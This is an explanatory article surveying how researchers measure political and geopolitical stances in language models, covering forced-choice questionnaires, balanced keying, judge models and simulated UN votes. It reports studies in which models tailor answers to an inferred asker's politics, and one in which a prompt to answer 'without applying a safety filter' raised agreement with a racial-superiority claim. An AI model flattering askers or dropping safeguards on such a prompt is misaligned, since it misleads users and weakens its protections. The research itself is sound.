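# Political and geopolitical stances of language models: how they are measured and whether internal features can change them

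## What a political stance in a chatbot is

A chatbot has a political stance when its answers tend to favour one side of a political dispute. The dispute may be international, like the one over Taiwan, or domestic, like the one over abortion in the United States. Chatbots from different countries answer some questions about these disputes differently, and the same chatbot may answer differently in English and in Mandarin. These differences can arise at several points, from the text a developer trains the model on to the website that displays the answer.

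### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs are nearly identical. The same question can produce different answers at higher settings. While the model runs, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations, and some researchers try to change a model's political stance by altering these numbers directly.

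Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions of the next token across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which does little but continue text. Given a question about a border dispute, it may produce a newspaper paragraph, a forum argument or more questions. Its probabilities follow the mix of viewpoints in the collection. If most pages about a war describe it as an invasion, "invasion" becomes a likely next word. *Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) treats it as inevitable that models inherit ideological and cultural perspectives in this way.

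Post-training turns the base model into the chat model that users talk to. The developer trains it first on example answers and then on ratings, which makes the kinds of answers raters prefer more likely. This stage gives the model its conversational manner and its habits of hedging, declining to answer, and choosing one term over another. Pacheco and colleagues point out that it can also introduce a political slant or strengthen an existing one, whether or not the developer intends it.

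Chinese regulation covers both stages. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes technical requirements from February 2024 for services open to the public in China. Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal or harmful", and may not use material that the state blocks, including Wikipedia. The finished model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The slant in a Chinese model's answer on Taiwan could therefore come from either stage, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer alone.

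Some influences on a chatbot's political answers lie outside the model's parameters. A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. It might set the language and tone or forbid discussion of elections, and two companies that run the same model with different system prompts can get different political answers. A website may also filter what the model writes. In early 2025, Pacheco and colleagues asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 50 geopolitical questions through their public websites. DeepSeek's site did not answer six of them. The researchers saw text begin to appear before a stock message suggesting another topic replaced it, so the model had started an answer and the site had removed it.

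A person who ran DeepSeek-R1 on a private computer would not encounter that filter. People can run the model themselves because it is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the parameters. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) consider this term more precise than "open-source", since published weights may come with a restrictive licence or without information about the training data. Outsiders can download an open-weight model, retrain it and inspect its activations. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, so outsiders have to study them mostly through the text they produce.

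### A tendency under stated conditions

A political stance in a chatbot is a tendency of its output to favour one side under stated test conditions. A single answer does not establish a tendency, since it may be due to chance. The conditions need to be stated because many things can shape an answer, including the model version, the language and wording of the question, the system prompt and how the question reached the model. The definition does not require the model to believe anything. If a model blames the same country in 80 of 100 trials, that is evidence of a stance whether or not models can have beliefs.

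Test conditions made a large difference in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment from a research institute in Bratislava. In April 2026 its author asked four Chinese models about 37 countries and territories and counted the answers in which material about China, often in official phrasing, displaced the country asked about. On the ten most affected topics, the average rate was 24 per cent in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, one of the four, it was roughly 14 per cent in both languages. A statement such as "Chinese models repeat the party line" omits the language and the model, both of which changed the result considerably here. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) varies the language of the prompt and the origin of the model separately.

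A model's answers can also depend on how it is accessed. CEIAS sent its questions through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models, and the companies that serve a model there may add system prompts or run altered versions. The figures therefore describe what an OpenRouter user would have seen that month, and the published weights might behave differently when run locally.

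A national stance is a tendency to favour the positions or image of one state over another's. A partisan stance is a tendency to favour one side of a country's domestic politics. A model could defend American foreign policy in every dispute with China and still lean towards the Democrats on taxation, so a test of one stance is a poor measure of the other. Some questions involve both. For example, an answer about American tariffs on China may favour a country, a party, or a country's interests as one party sees them.

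### Four ways a stance can appear

Suppose a Norwegian and a Swedish border patrol exchange fire at a river crossing and two Swedish guards die. Each government accuses the other side of firing first. A joint commission later finds that the Norwegian patrol was 300 metres inside Sweden, but cannot establish who fired first. A user asks a chatbot what happened.

The chatbot may take a side, for example by saying that Norway acted in self-defence and Sweden is to blame. Such answers are the easiest to detect and count.

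A chatbot may instead answer using one side's wording. "Norwegian forces responded to a provocation in the frontier zone" contains no verdict, but "responded" presupposes that the Swedes started it, and "frontier zone" leaves unclear whose territory the patrol was in. This is called framing, or state-aligned framing when the terms are ones a government prefers.

Omission is harder to see. An answer could report the deaths and the mutual accusations in an even tone, with every sentence true, and leave out the commission's finding about the 300 metres. A reader who has never heard of the finding will not notice that it is missing. To detect the gap, a researcher needs a list of the facts that a full answer should contain, and choosing those facts takes judgement.

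Finally, the chatbot may refuse to discuss the matter. A single refusal is weak evidence of a stance. Refusals become evidence of a national stance if the chatbot declines questions about Norway's conduct but answers the same questions about Sweden's. Refusing questions about both countries can still favor one of them, because silence tends to benefit the country with more to hide.

Answers often combine these. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, how Australia views the international order, the answer opened with Australia's dedication to world peace and moved within a sentence to China's development under the Communist Party. It used official Chinese phrasing and omitted Australia's actual views.

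A false statement is a different kind of fault. Whether the Norwegians were entitled to shoot is a matter of opinion, and people who accept the same facts can disagree about it. It is a fact that two guards died, so an answer that denies it is wrong whichever country it helps. Who fired first is also a factual question, but the answer is unknown, so a confident claim either way overstates the evidence. Ordinary questions mix fact and opinion. "Does Taiwan belong to China?", one of the 50 questions from Pacheco and colleagues, combines the settled question of who governs the island with the disputed question of who has rightful title to it. Studies differ in which part they score. The CEIAS scale measures only the intrusion of Chinese material, so an answer full of errors about Estonia could still get a perfect score. To score the disputed part, a researcher also needs some idea of what a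 neutral answer would be, and there are several competing definitions.

### Log-odds and judge models

Some tests give the model two fixed answers, say "Norway" and "Sweden" to the question of who was at fault, and read the probability of each directly from the model. Researchers often report the result as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

log-odds = ln( P(Norway) / P(Sweden) )

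At zero, the model favours neither answer. At +1 the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "Norway", and at +3 about 20 to 1. Negative values favour "Sweden" in the same proportions. If these are the only possible answers, +1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of "Norway" and +3 to 95 per cent. The scale makes shifts easy to compare because a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 wherever the model started.

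The log-odds between two answers can also mislead, because they don't show how likely the model is to give either one. A model that gives "Norway" a probability of 0.2 per cent and "Sweden" 0.01 per cent has log-odds of +3 in favour of Norway, but in free conversation it would nearly always write something else, perhaps that the evidence is unclear.

Free-form answers come with no such number. A study may collect thousands of them, and human readers are slow, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores each answer according to written instructions. CEIAS asked each of its four models 1,480 questions in each language and used Claude, Anthropic's model, as the judge. A score of 0 meant that the answer dealt with the country in question and mentioned China only where relevant, while a 3 meant that it barely discussed the country and resembled Beijing's official rhetoric.

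Judge models make systematic errors, many of which have nothing to do with politics. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists nine biases, including that scores can depend on which of two answers comes first, on emotional tone, or on whether an answer sides with a majority. Many judges also give longer answers higher scores. Most of the models tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026) did so, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) considers a judge's preference for its own output especially worrying because it can directly undermine the evaluation.

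For political work, the more serious problem is that a judge model may have a stance itself. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. When the prompt named no author, the four models gave largely similar ratings. When it attributed the statements to a Chinese person, all four agreed with them less, and Germani and Spitale report the largest drop in DeepSeek's model. A judge model that is told the source of an answer may therefore give it a different score because of that source.

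Pacheco and colleagues asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to rate how much their answers disagreed, without revealing which model wrote which. DeepSeek's site returned no rating for 12 questions. DeepSeek had originally answered six of these without trouble, but ChatGPT's answer, now part of the prompt, triggered the site's filter. When a model judges answers, researchers can hide the source of each answer, swap the order and have people check a sample. CEIAS acknowledges that it had no fully blinded human panel. Its judge was Claude, which an American company makes, so any national stance in Claude could have affected the scores.

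### How widely other products reuse these models

A stance in an open-weight model can spread well beyond its developer's chatbot, because other companies build on the weights. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives (versions that someone has retrained, extended or compressed) of Alibaba's Qwen models in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Google's open models had 82,506, and Meta's about 58,000. Qwen models were downloaded from the site about 2.045 billion times in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Lambert and Brand find that the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026.

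Many derivatives change little. A mid-2026 breakdown by Hugging Face gives a somewhat lower total for Qwen, 134,553 derivatives. Of these, 94,320 were adapters, small sets of added parameters that leave the original weights in place.

Download counts are a rough guide to use. Lambert and Brand note that automated software tests and bots inflate them, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one. Traffic figures nevertheless show the same pattern. In the week of 2 to 8 November 2026, Chinese models processed 55 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and led American ones for the 28th week running, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site. Among large companies, however, open models account for 19 per cent of usage and 4 per cent of spending, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market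 study from an investor in Anthropic.

Much of this traffic doesn't involve political questions. Menlo Ventures attributes 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens to agents, programs that carry out tasks such as coding on their own. 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026) reports that one American product of this kind, Composer 2 from the coding company Cursor, builds on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A stance on Taiwan matters little in such products, but it matters more in a general assistant that a local company has adapted and sells under its own name.

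Ito and Takaguchi tested that case in Japan, where they found at least 19 models built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. They asked 25 open models 300 questions in Chinese about subversion, national security and separatism, taken from a Chinese test collection. The 17 Chinese models refused or answered with a reservation 40.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.7 per cent for four Japanese derivatives of Qwen and 5.8 per cent for four of Meta's Llama models. Some of the Chinese behaviour apparently survived the retraining, but it is hard to tell how much. The Chinese group included families other than Qwen, and the researchers searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot answer", which would miss a fluent answer in official terms.

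## Tests that force a choice

A forced-choice test gives a model a few fixed answers and requires it to pick one. Researchers like the format because fixed answers are easy to count and compare across models. In an agree/disagree item, the model reads a proposition and the researcher converts its answer into a number, for instance +2 for "strongly agree", +1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and −2 for "strongly disagree". In a pick-a-side item, the model chooses between two countries, parties or accounts of an event. The score is the share of trials in which the model chose each side, or the log-odds of choosing one over the other.

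Many studies use the Political Compass Test, a public website with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral answer. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. The site does not publish its weights, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed them by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that a model which strongly disagrees with every proposition scores 0 on the economic scale but +4.36 on the social scale, on the authoritarian side. A constant answer cancels out on the economic scale because agreement counts towards the left in nine items and towards the right in nine, but it does not cancel out on the social scale, where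 the items split 12 to 31.

### What distorts the answers

People filling in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which is known as acquiescence bias. Language models show similar biases, though not always in the same direction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts, worded in several forms. When an English question changed from a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", to a yes/no question, answers equivalent to the second label rose by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. The models favoured the word "no" itself, and four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" has the opposite meaning. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

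Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on 48 Swiss federal referendums. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of them and Mistral Large on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A test with only progressive proposals would have made both models look right-wing.

The order of the answers also affects the results. *QSTN* (2025) reports that all nine models favoured an answer more when it was last in the list, and that Llama-3.1-8B picked one option over 20 times as often in that position. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can rotate the order to remove the effect from the average, but this may hide the bias. If a model always picks the answer labelled A, rotation splits its answers equally between the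 two sides, so it looks neutral even though its choices don't depend on what the answers say. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes this artefact in tests of models' values.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's score. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) changed only the question that introduced each Political Compass proposition. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one when they asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and −3.2 and −4.4 when they asked it to "state" its opinion. The distance between these two results is larger than the distance the Political Compass site put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

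Some researchers read the probabilities of the permitted answers directly from the model and rescale them to add up to 100 per cent. As with log-odds, the result can mislead when the model would nearly always write something else. For example, probabilities of 2 and 1 per cent become 67 and 33 per cent. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) drops answers outside the permitted set before rescaling, and Debevc and colleagues also calculate over the four permitted answers alone. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) is stricter and excludes cases where the valid answers have a combined probability below 90 per cent. The most probable first token may also differ from the answer the model would write out in full, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out.

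Finally, a model may adapt its answer to whoever seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three American and British-style political questionnaires to six models and collected 30,990 responses. On 500 strongly partisan survey items, the models answered more like Democrats than like Republicans 70 to 77 per cent of the time. After the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent. With no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted three times out of four. The usual test prompt may therefore already suggest to the model that a left-leaning academic is asking.

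### Balanced keying

Survey researchers control for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by asking each question in both directions. This technique is called balanced keying. For example, one proposition in this section's main study is that an official American promise to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the region than to undermine it. The reversed version swaps "preserve" and "undermine". A model that agrees with both contradicts itself, which is evidence of acquiescence.

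Suppose that each score is the sum of a habit of agreeing, *h*, and a conviction, *c*, meaning the part that depends on what the proposition says:

score for the proposition = h + c

score for the reversal = h − c

Conviction, *c*, is then half the difference between the two scores, and habit, *h*, is half their sum. If a model scores +2 on the proposition and +1 on the reversal, its conviction is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and its habit is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. It agreed both times, mostly out of habit, with a slight preference for the first version. Scores of +1 and −1 give a conviction of 1 and a habit of 0. Two scores of +2 give a conviction of 0, although a test with only the first version would have recorded the strongest possible support for the American commitment.

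The sum is an approximation, since answers cannot go above +2. A model with a habit of 1.5 and a conviction of 1 should score 2.5 on a proposition and 0.5 on its reversal, but the first score is capped at 2, so the estimated conviction falls to 0.75. Balanced keying therefore tends to understate the convictions of models that agree with nearly everything. It also doesn't remove the influence of the asker. A model that tailors its answers to a Republican asker will agree with a conservative proposition and reject its reversal, just as a model with conservative convictions would.

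### Eleven models on disputes between the United States and China

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to disputes between the United States and China. The latest version covers five Chinese models, five American ones and the European Mistral Small, most of them current in spring 2026. It uses one proposition for each of seven topics: Taiwan, tariffs, the South China Sea, Xinjiang, semiconductors, China's alternatives to the dollar, and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Each model answered every proposition and its reversal 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 responses. The instructions around the proposition varied at random.

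The researchers put all answers on one scale from −2, most pro-Chinese, to +2, most pro-American, by reversing the sign of a score whenever agreement favoured China. A tendency to agree therefore pushes a model's scores on the two versions of a proposition in opposite directions. The average of the two scores, called net bias, measures the model's stance, and half the gap between them, called swing, reflects its tendency to agree.

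The topic explained 9.2 per cent of the variation in the responses, the developer's country 9.1 per cent and the language of the question 8.8 per cent. These effects were mostly additive, so a Chinese model answering in Mandarin showed both the country shift and the language shift. About a quarter of the variation was noise between repetitions of the same question, and much of the rest came from differences between models of the same origin. The near equality of the three factors depends on what the researchers chose to compare. The average shift from English was 0.84 points for Mandarin but only 0.12 for Portuguese.

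All five Chinese models leaned towards China, with scores from −1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to −0.35 for GLM 5.1. The American models ranged from −0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to +0.52 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the study tested only one model per developer, it can't separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of its training methods. The gap between the two groups was 1.50 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on alternatives to the dollar, where both groups took the pro-Chinese side.

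Averaged over the topics, all 11 models were more pro-Chinese in Mandarin, but there were exceptions on single topics. On Taiwan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 became more pro-American in Mandarin. The experiment does not show whether the shift comes from the training text or from post-training. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) also found that models tend to support the country whose language the prompt uses.

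Guey and colleagues illustrate the value of their method with two models that had the same swing, 0.22. Qwen3.6 Plus had a stance of −0.73, clearly pro-Chinese, while Mistral Small had a stance of +0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mistral was also the most inclined of the 11 models to agree, so a test that only counted agreement would have assigned it whichever side the propositions favoured.

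Mistral's average answer over both versions was +1.22, so its habit of agreeing, *h* in the formula above, was far larger than 0.22. The researchers probably averaged over topics before calculating the swing. Agreement counts as pro-American on four topics and pro-Chinese on three, so most of a general habit of agreeing cancels out in that average. Two models with the same swing may therefore differ considerably in how readily they agree. The stance scores do not have this problem, because the habit cancels within each topic.

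Both models' stances also depend on the language of the question. Qwen's English answers on Taiwan, Xinjiang and the Belt and Road averaged almost exactly zero. In Mandarin it scored −1.98 on Xinjiang and −1.79 on the Belt and Road, but only −0.09 on Taiwan. Mistral scored +0.41 on the South China Sea in English and −1.32 in Mandarin. Its overall average is neutral, but calling it neutral would mislead someone asking about the South China Sea in Mandarin.

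Each topic has only one proposition, so the scores depend heavily on its wording and on which answer counts as pro-Chinese. An economist in Washington who thinks tariffs on China do more harm than good would score as pro-Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 scored −1.25 on that item, which is more pro-Chinese than any of the five Chinese models but hard to read as a bias towards Beijing. The scale also scores both refusals and balanced answers as zero. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite refused or gave a balanced answer 80 per cent of the time on the Belt and Road and 27 per cent on tariffs, which pulled its average towards zero.

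### Choosing between national accounts of history

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested models on 109 historical events from conflicts involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, including the First Opium War and the Korean War. For each event, they gave the model a neutral description and two accounts, each from one country's viewpoint, and asked which account was correct. The model could also answer that both were misleading or both were equally correct, so the test did not force it to take a side.

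The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the Chinese Qwen2.5 72B and the Russian GigaChat-Max. The table gives the results for the 14 events involving the United States and China, as percentages of answers. Each event was run three times, so every percentage is based on 42 answers.

| Model | Chose US account | Chose Chinese account | Chose US account, asked to be unbiased | Chose US account, countries named | Chose "both misleading", names swapped |
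|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 19 | 83 | 71 | 43 |
| GigaChat-Max | 71 | 14 | 67 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31 | 21 | 36 | 24 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29 | 24 | 24 | 38 | 76 |

The preferences did not follow the developers' nationality. GigaChat also chose the American account over the Soviet one in 64 per cent of cases, and Qwen slightly preferred the American account to the Chinese one. GPT-4o-mini was the most pro-American model both here and in the experiment by Guey and colleagues, which is some evidence that the two tests measure the same thing.

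Adding a request for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes had little effect, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the American account one more time out of 42. But when asked to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese account in at least 93 per cent of cases. Models evidently follow an instruction to take a side much more easily than a general request to be unbiased, perhaps because the general request does not tell them which of their answers are biased. In the study by Alali and colleagues, prompting changed some stances, but no technique changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians.

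The accounts in the original test had no country labels. When the researchers added them, GigaChat mostly stopped choosing the American account and called the two equally correct in 62 per cent of cases, while Llama chose the American account more often. The researchers then swapped the labels, presenting the American account as China's and the Chinese account as America's, and three of the four models mostly or often answered that both were misleading. That answer may be sensible, since both labels were false, but it makes this version of the test a poor measure of whether a model's choice depends on a country's name or its arguments.

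A model that prefers one country's account of an event isn't necessarily biased. That account may be closer to the historical record, and the study has no independent rating of accuracy. Language models drafted some of the accounts and the researchers then reviewed and edited them, so one side's case may also be better written than the other's.

### The case against forcing a choice

If a model takes a side only under pressure, its choice may be a poor guide to how it normally answers. Röttger and colleagues argued this in 2024. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model choose. They then gave the test to ten models, none newer than January 2024, without such a prompt. Four models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers, from a version of Mistral 7B, was 76 per cent.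 Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and 6 were refusals. Both versions of GPT-4 mostly gave no valid answer even when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose a job and a grandmother would die.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance on a proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. The researchers concluded that claims about a model's politics should be limited to the setting tested.

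Those models are long out of date, and newer ones follow answer formats more reliably. In the experiment by Guey and colleagues, 92 per cent of responses needed no interpretation. But the instability remains. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 different configurations, varying the instructions, the order and labels of the answers, and the language (14 in all). The direction was fairly robust, with the larger models leaning libertarian-left on average, but changing the language alone often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One instruction, to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter", raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step scale when the models answered in chat form.

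Their study also shows why a score near the centre is hard to interpret. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, scored near the centre in every configuration they averaged, even when they told it to play a Marxist or a free-market libertarian. Half of its individual answers pointed towards the libertarian left, as expected by chance, compared with about 70 per cent for the largest Gemma model. The small model's answers barely depended on the propositions, so its score does not reflect centrist views.

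Another objection is that the format rules out a balanced answer. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of the format, since the model it examined wrote balanced text when given open-ended prompts. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models comparing values could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so in 48 to 100 per cent of cases. A test without those options would have recorded a preference in each of these cases.

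Barmettler questions whether questionnaire answers predict anything else. On a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, 66 models were to the left of the average member of parliament. But when eight leading models voted on 48 referendums, most agreed more with the centre and centre-right parties than with the left. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Eight models are too few to rule out a connection, and the referendum test also forced a choice between yes and no. The result still gives reason to doubt that a model that endorses left-wing principles will support left-wing laws.

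### What paired questions and open-ended checks can answer

Guey and colleagues reply that forced choice is unreliable mainly when a test asks each question in only one direction. Röttger and colleagues' 2024 results partly support this. Every reversal they found went from agreement in the multiple-choice test to disagreement in free text. Either a tendency to agree with multiple-choice propositions or a tendency to disagree in free text would produce this pattern. Testing reversed propositions could have distinguished the two. Asking in both directions also works for questions that make a model pick a side. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) asks which of two countries acted more justifiably, then which acted less justifiably, and discards scenarios where the model's choice doesn't switch to the other country.

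Pairs also give a model some way to express a balanced view. A model that rates the two effects of an American commitment to Taiwan as equal can disagree with both versions and get a stance score of zero. But a model that tends to disagree regardless of the statement also scores zero, as does one that refuses to answer. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to read the model's open-ended answers.

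Several recent studies therefore combine the formats. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds free-text answers to a five-point agreement scale, because the scale may encourage models to agree. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures a model's stance on the same politician's post with five direct questions and two open-ended tasks, replying to the post and commenting on it. Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer and then choose the option that matched it. In ordinary chat, the scores were about 0.7 points further left and more libertarian than in the direct test, a difference that could be due to chance. When Qwen models reasoned at length first, the differences grew to 1.9 points on the economic scale and 1.5 on the social one, though only 12 prompts per model were the same in both tests.

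Models also lean left in open-ended answers, which suggests that the forced-choice format is not the only cause. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examines which arguments six models include in free text, which they put first and which they develop at length. All six lean libertarian-left on every measure. An answer can discuss both sides and still favour one through its choice and arrangement of arguments. The lean is often slight, and its size varies with the measure. On economic questions, Grok 4 opened with the left-wing side 52 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 61 per cent.

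## United Nations votes and swapped country names

In most of the tests described so far, researchers wrote the propositions themselves, so the wording of a single item could decide which side a model appeared to take. United Nations resolutions avoid part of this problem because governments wrote them and have already voted on them. Researchers can have a model vote on the same texts and compare its choices with those of nearly 200 states. Other experiments keep a text fixed and change only the name of a country in it, so a consistent change in the answers must come from the name. The two designs seem to give conflicting results, since the same versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini came out close to Russia in one study and rated policies lower for having Russian support in another.

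### Four models vote in the General Assembly

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model vote on 5,555 United Nations General Assembly resolutions. These are all the resolutions that the Assembly adopted in its regular sessions from 1946 to 2025 by a recorded vote in which countries did not all vote the same way. Each model received the resolution's title, date, agenda item and full text, and answered "support", "abstain" or "oppose". The prompt instructed it to judge only the content and not to assume that it represented any country.

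GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions, while DeepSeek supported 37.8 per cent and opposed 44.8 per cent. High support is normal in the Assembly, where Mexico supported 92.6 per cent of the resolutions it voted on and China 84.8 per cent.

To compare a model with a country, Chupilkin coded opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as +1, and calculated an S-score, a measure that political scientists use for the similarity of two states' foreign policies:

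S = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / (4 × number of votes)

Suppose a model supports two resolutions and abstains on a third, while a country supports the first and opposes the other two. The differences are 0, 2 and 1, their squares add to 5, and S = 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58. S ranges from 0 for opposite records to 1 for identical ones.

S-scores depend heavily on how often each side votes yes. A program that voted yes on every resolution would score at least 0.85 with China, and 0.96 if China had abstained whenever it did not vote yes. GPT-5 scores highest with Timor-Leste, at 0.982, followed by the Seychelles and Cape Verde. These small states also support nearly every resolution, so their high scores are weak evidence of geopolitical affinity with GPT-5.

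### From agreement to ideal points

Political scientists developed ideal-point models to deal with this problem. An ideal point is a country's estimated position on a single scale, here one that scholars usually read as closeness to the international order led by the United States. The model assumes that a country's inclination to support a resolution depends on its position, θ, and on a weight, β, that belongs to the resolution:

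inclination = β × θ + random error

A country's vote depends on where its inclination falls relative to two thresholds, which also differ between resolutions. For example, countries might oppose a resolution with a weight of −1 if their inclination is below −1, abstain if it is between −1 and −0.5, and support the resolution if it is above −0.5. Without the random error, a country at position −0.2 has an inclination of +0.2 and votes yes, a country at 0.8 abstains, and a country at 2.2 votes no. On a second resolution with the same thresholds but a weight of −0.1, all three would vote yes. Agreement on the second resolution is therefore very weak evidence of a country's position and has little effect on the ideal-point estimates, whereas the S-score counts both resolutions equally.

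Chupilkin estimated the positions, weights and thresholds together from 841,403 votes by countries and 22,220 by the four models. Resolutions that the Assembly passes repeatedly in similar words put the years on a common scale, so a position of 1 means roughly the same in 1975 as in 2015. The table shows the results, with distances to the five permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China.

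| Model | Support, all resolutions (%) | Support where the US voted no and China and Russia voted yes (%) | Position, 2001–2025 | Nearest permanent member (distance) | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3 | 96.1 | −0.17 | Russia (0.25) | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5 | 83.4 | −0.03 | Russia (0.14) | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8 | 65.2 | 0.24 | Russia (0.18) | 2.01 |
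| DeepSeek | 37.8 | 36.1 | 0.79 | France (0.41) | 1.46 |

All four models, including the three American ones, are farthest from the United States in ideal-point distance. The S-scores for the same years give a partly different ranking. China scores highest with GPT-5 (0.893), Gemini (0.850) and Claude (0.838), because China, like these models, supports a very large share of resolutions. On the votes that divide countries, the three models' choices look more like Russia's. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, is nearest to France on both measures, but its lowest S-score is with China.

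### What nearness to Russia means

The distances imply that the United States is at about 2.2 on the scale and Russia at about 0.1, where 0 is the average of all countries and years. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are therefore close to the middle of the Assembly, and Russia is the permanent member closest to the middle. The headline result is less dramatic than it sounds, because it is more accurate to describe the models as far from the United States, as most member states are, than as close to Russia.

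The models' votes on the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported also suggest that the models do not favour anti-American positions. If they did, they should have supported these resolutions more often than the rest, but all four supported them less often. GPT-5 supported 96.1 per cent of them, compared with 97.3 per cent overall, and DeepSeek's rate fell by less than two percentage points. Claude's rate fell the most, and it abstained on 637 of these resolutions.

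The texts of the resolutions explain much of the models' support. Many resolutions state a broad principle that few people would reject and attach provisions that governments dispute. A resolution on the right to food, which the Assembly adopted in 2020 by 187 votes to 2, calls hunger an outrage but also covers trade and technology transfer. A 2024 resolution against an arms race in outer space, which fifty states voted against, calls for peaceful use and verifiable agreements, and its preamble welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia. All four models supported both resolutions, while the United States opposed both. A government weighs the whole text, the precedent it sets and its effect on allies, but a model asked for a one-word verdict on the content may respond mainly to the principle.

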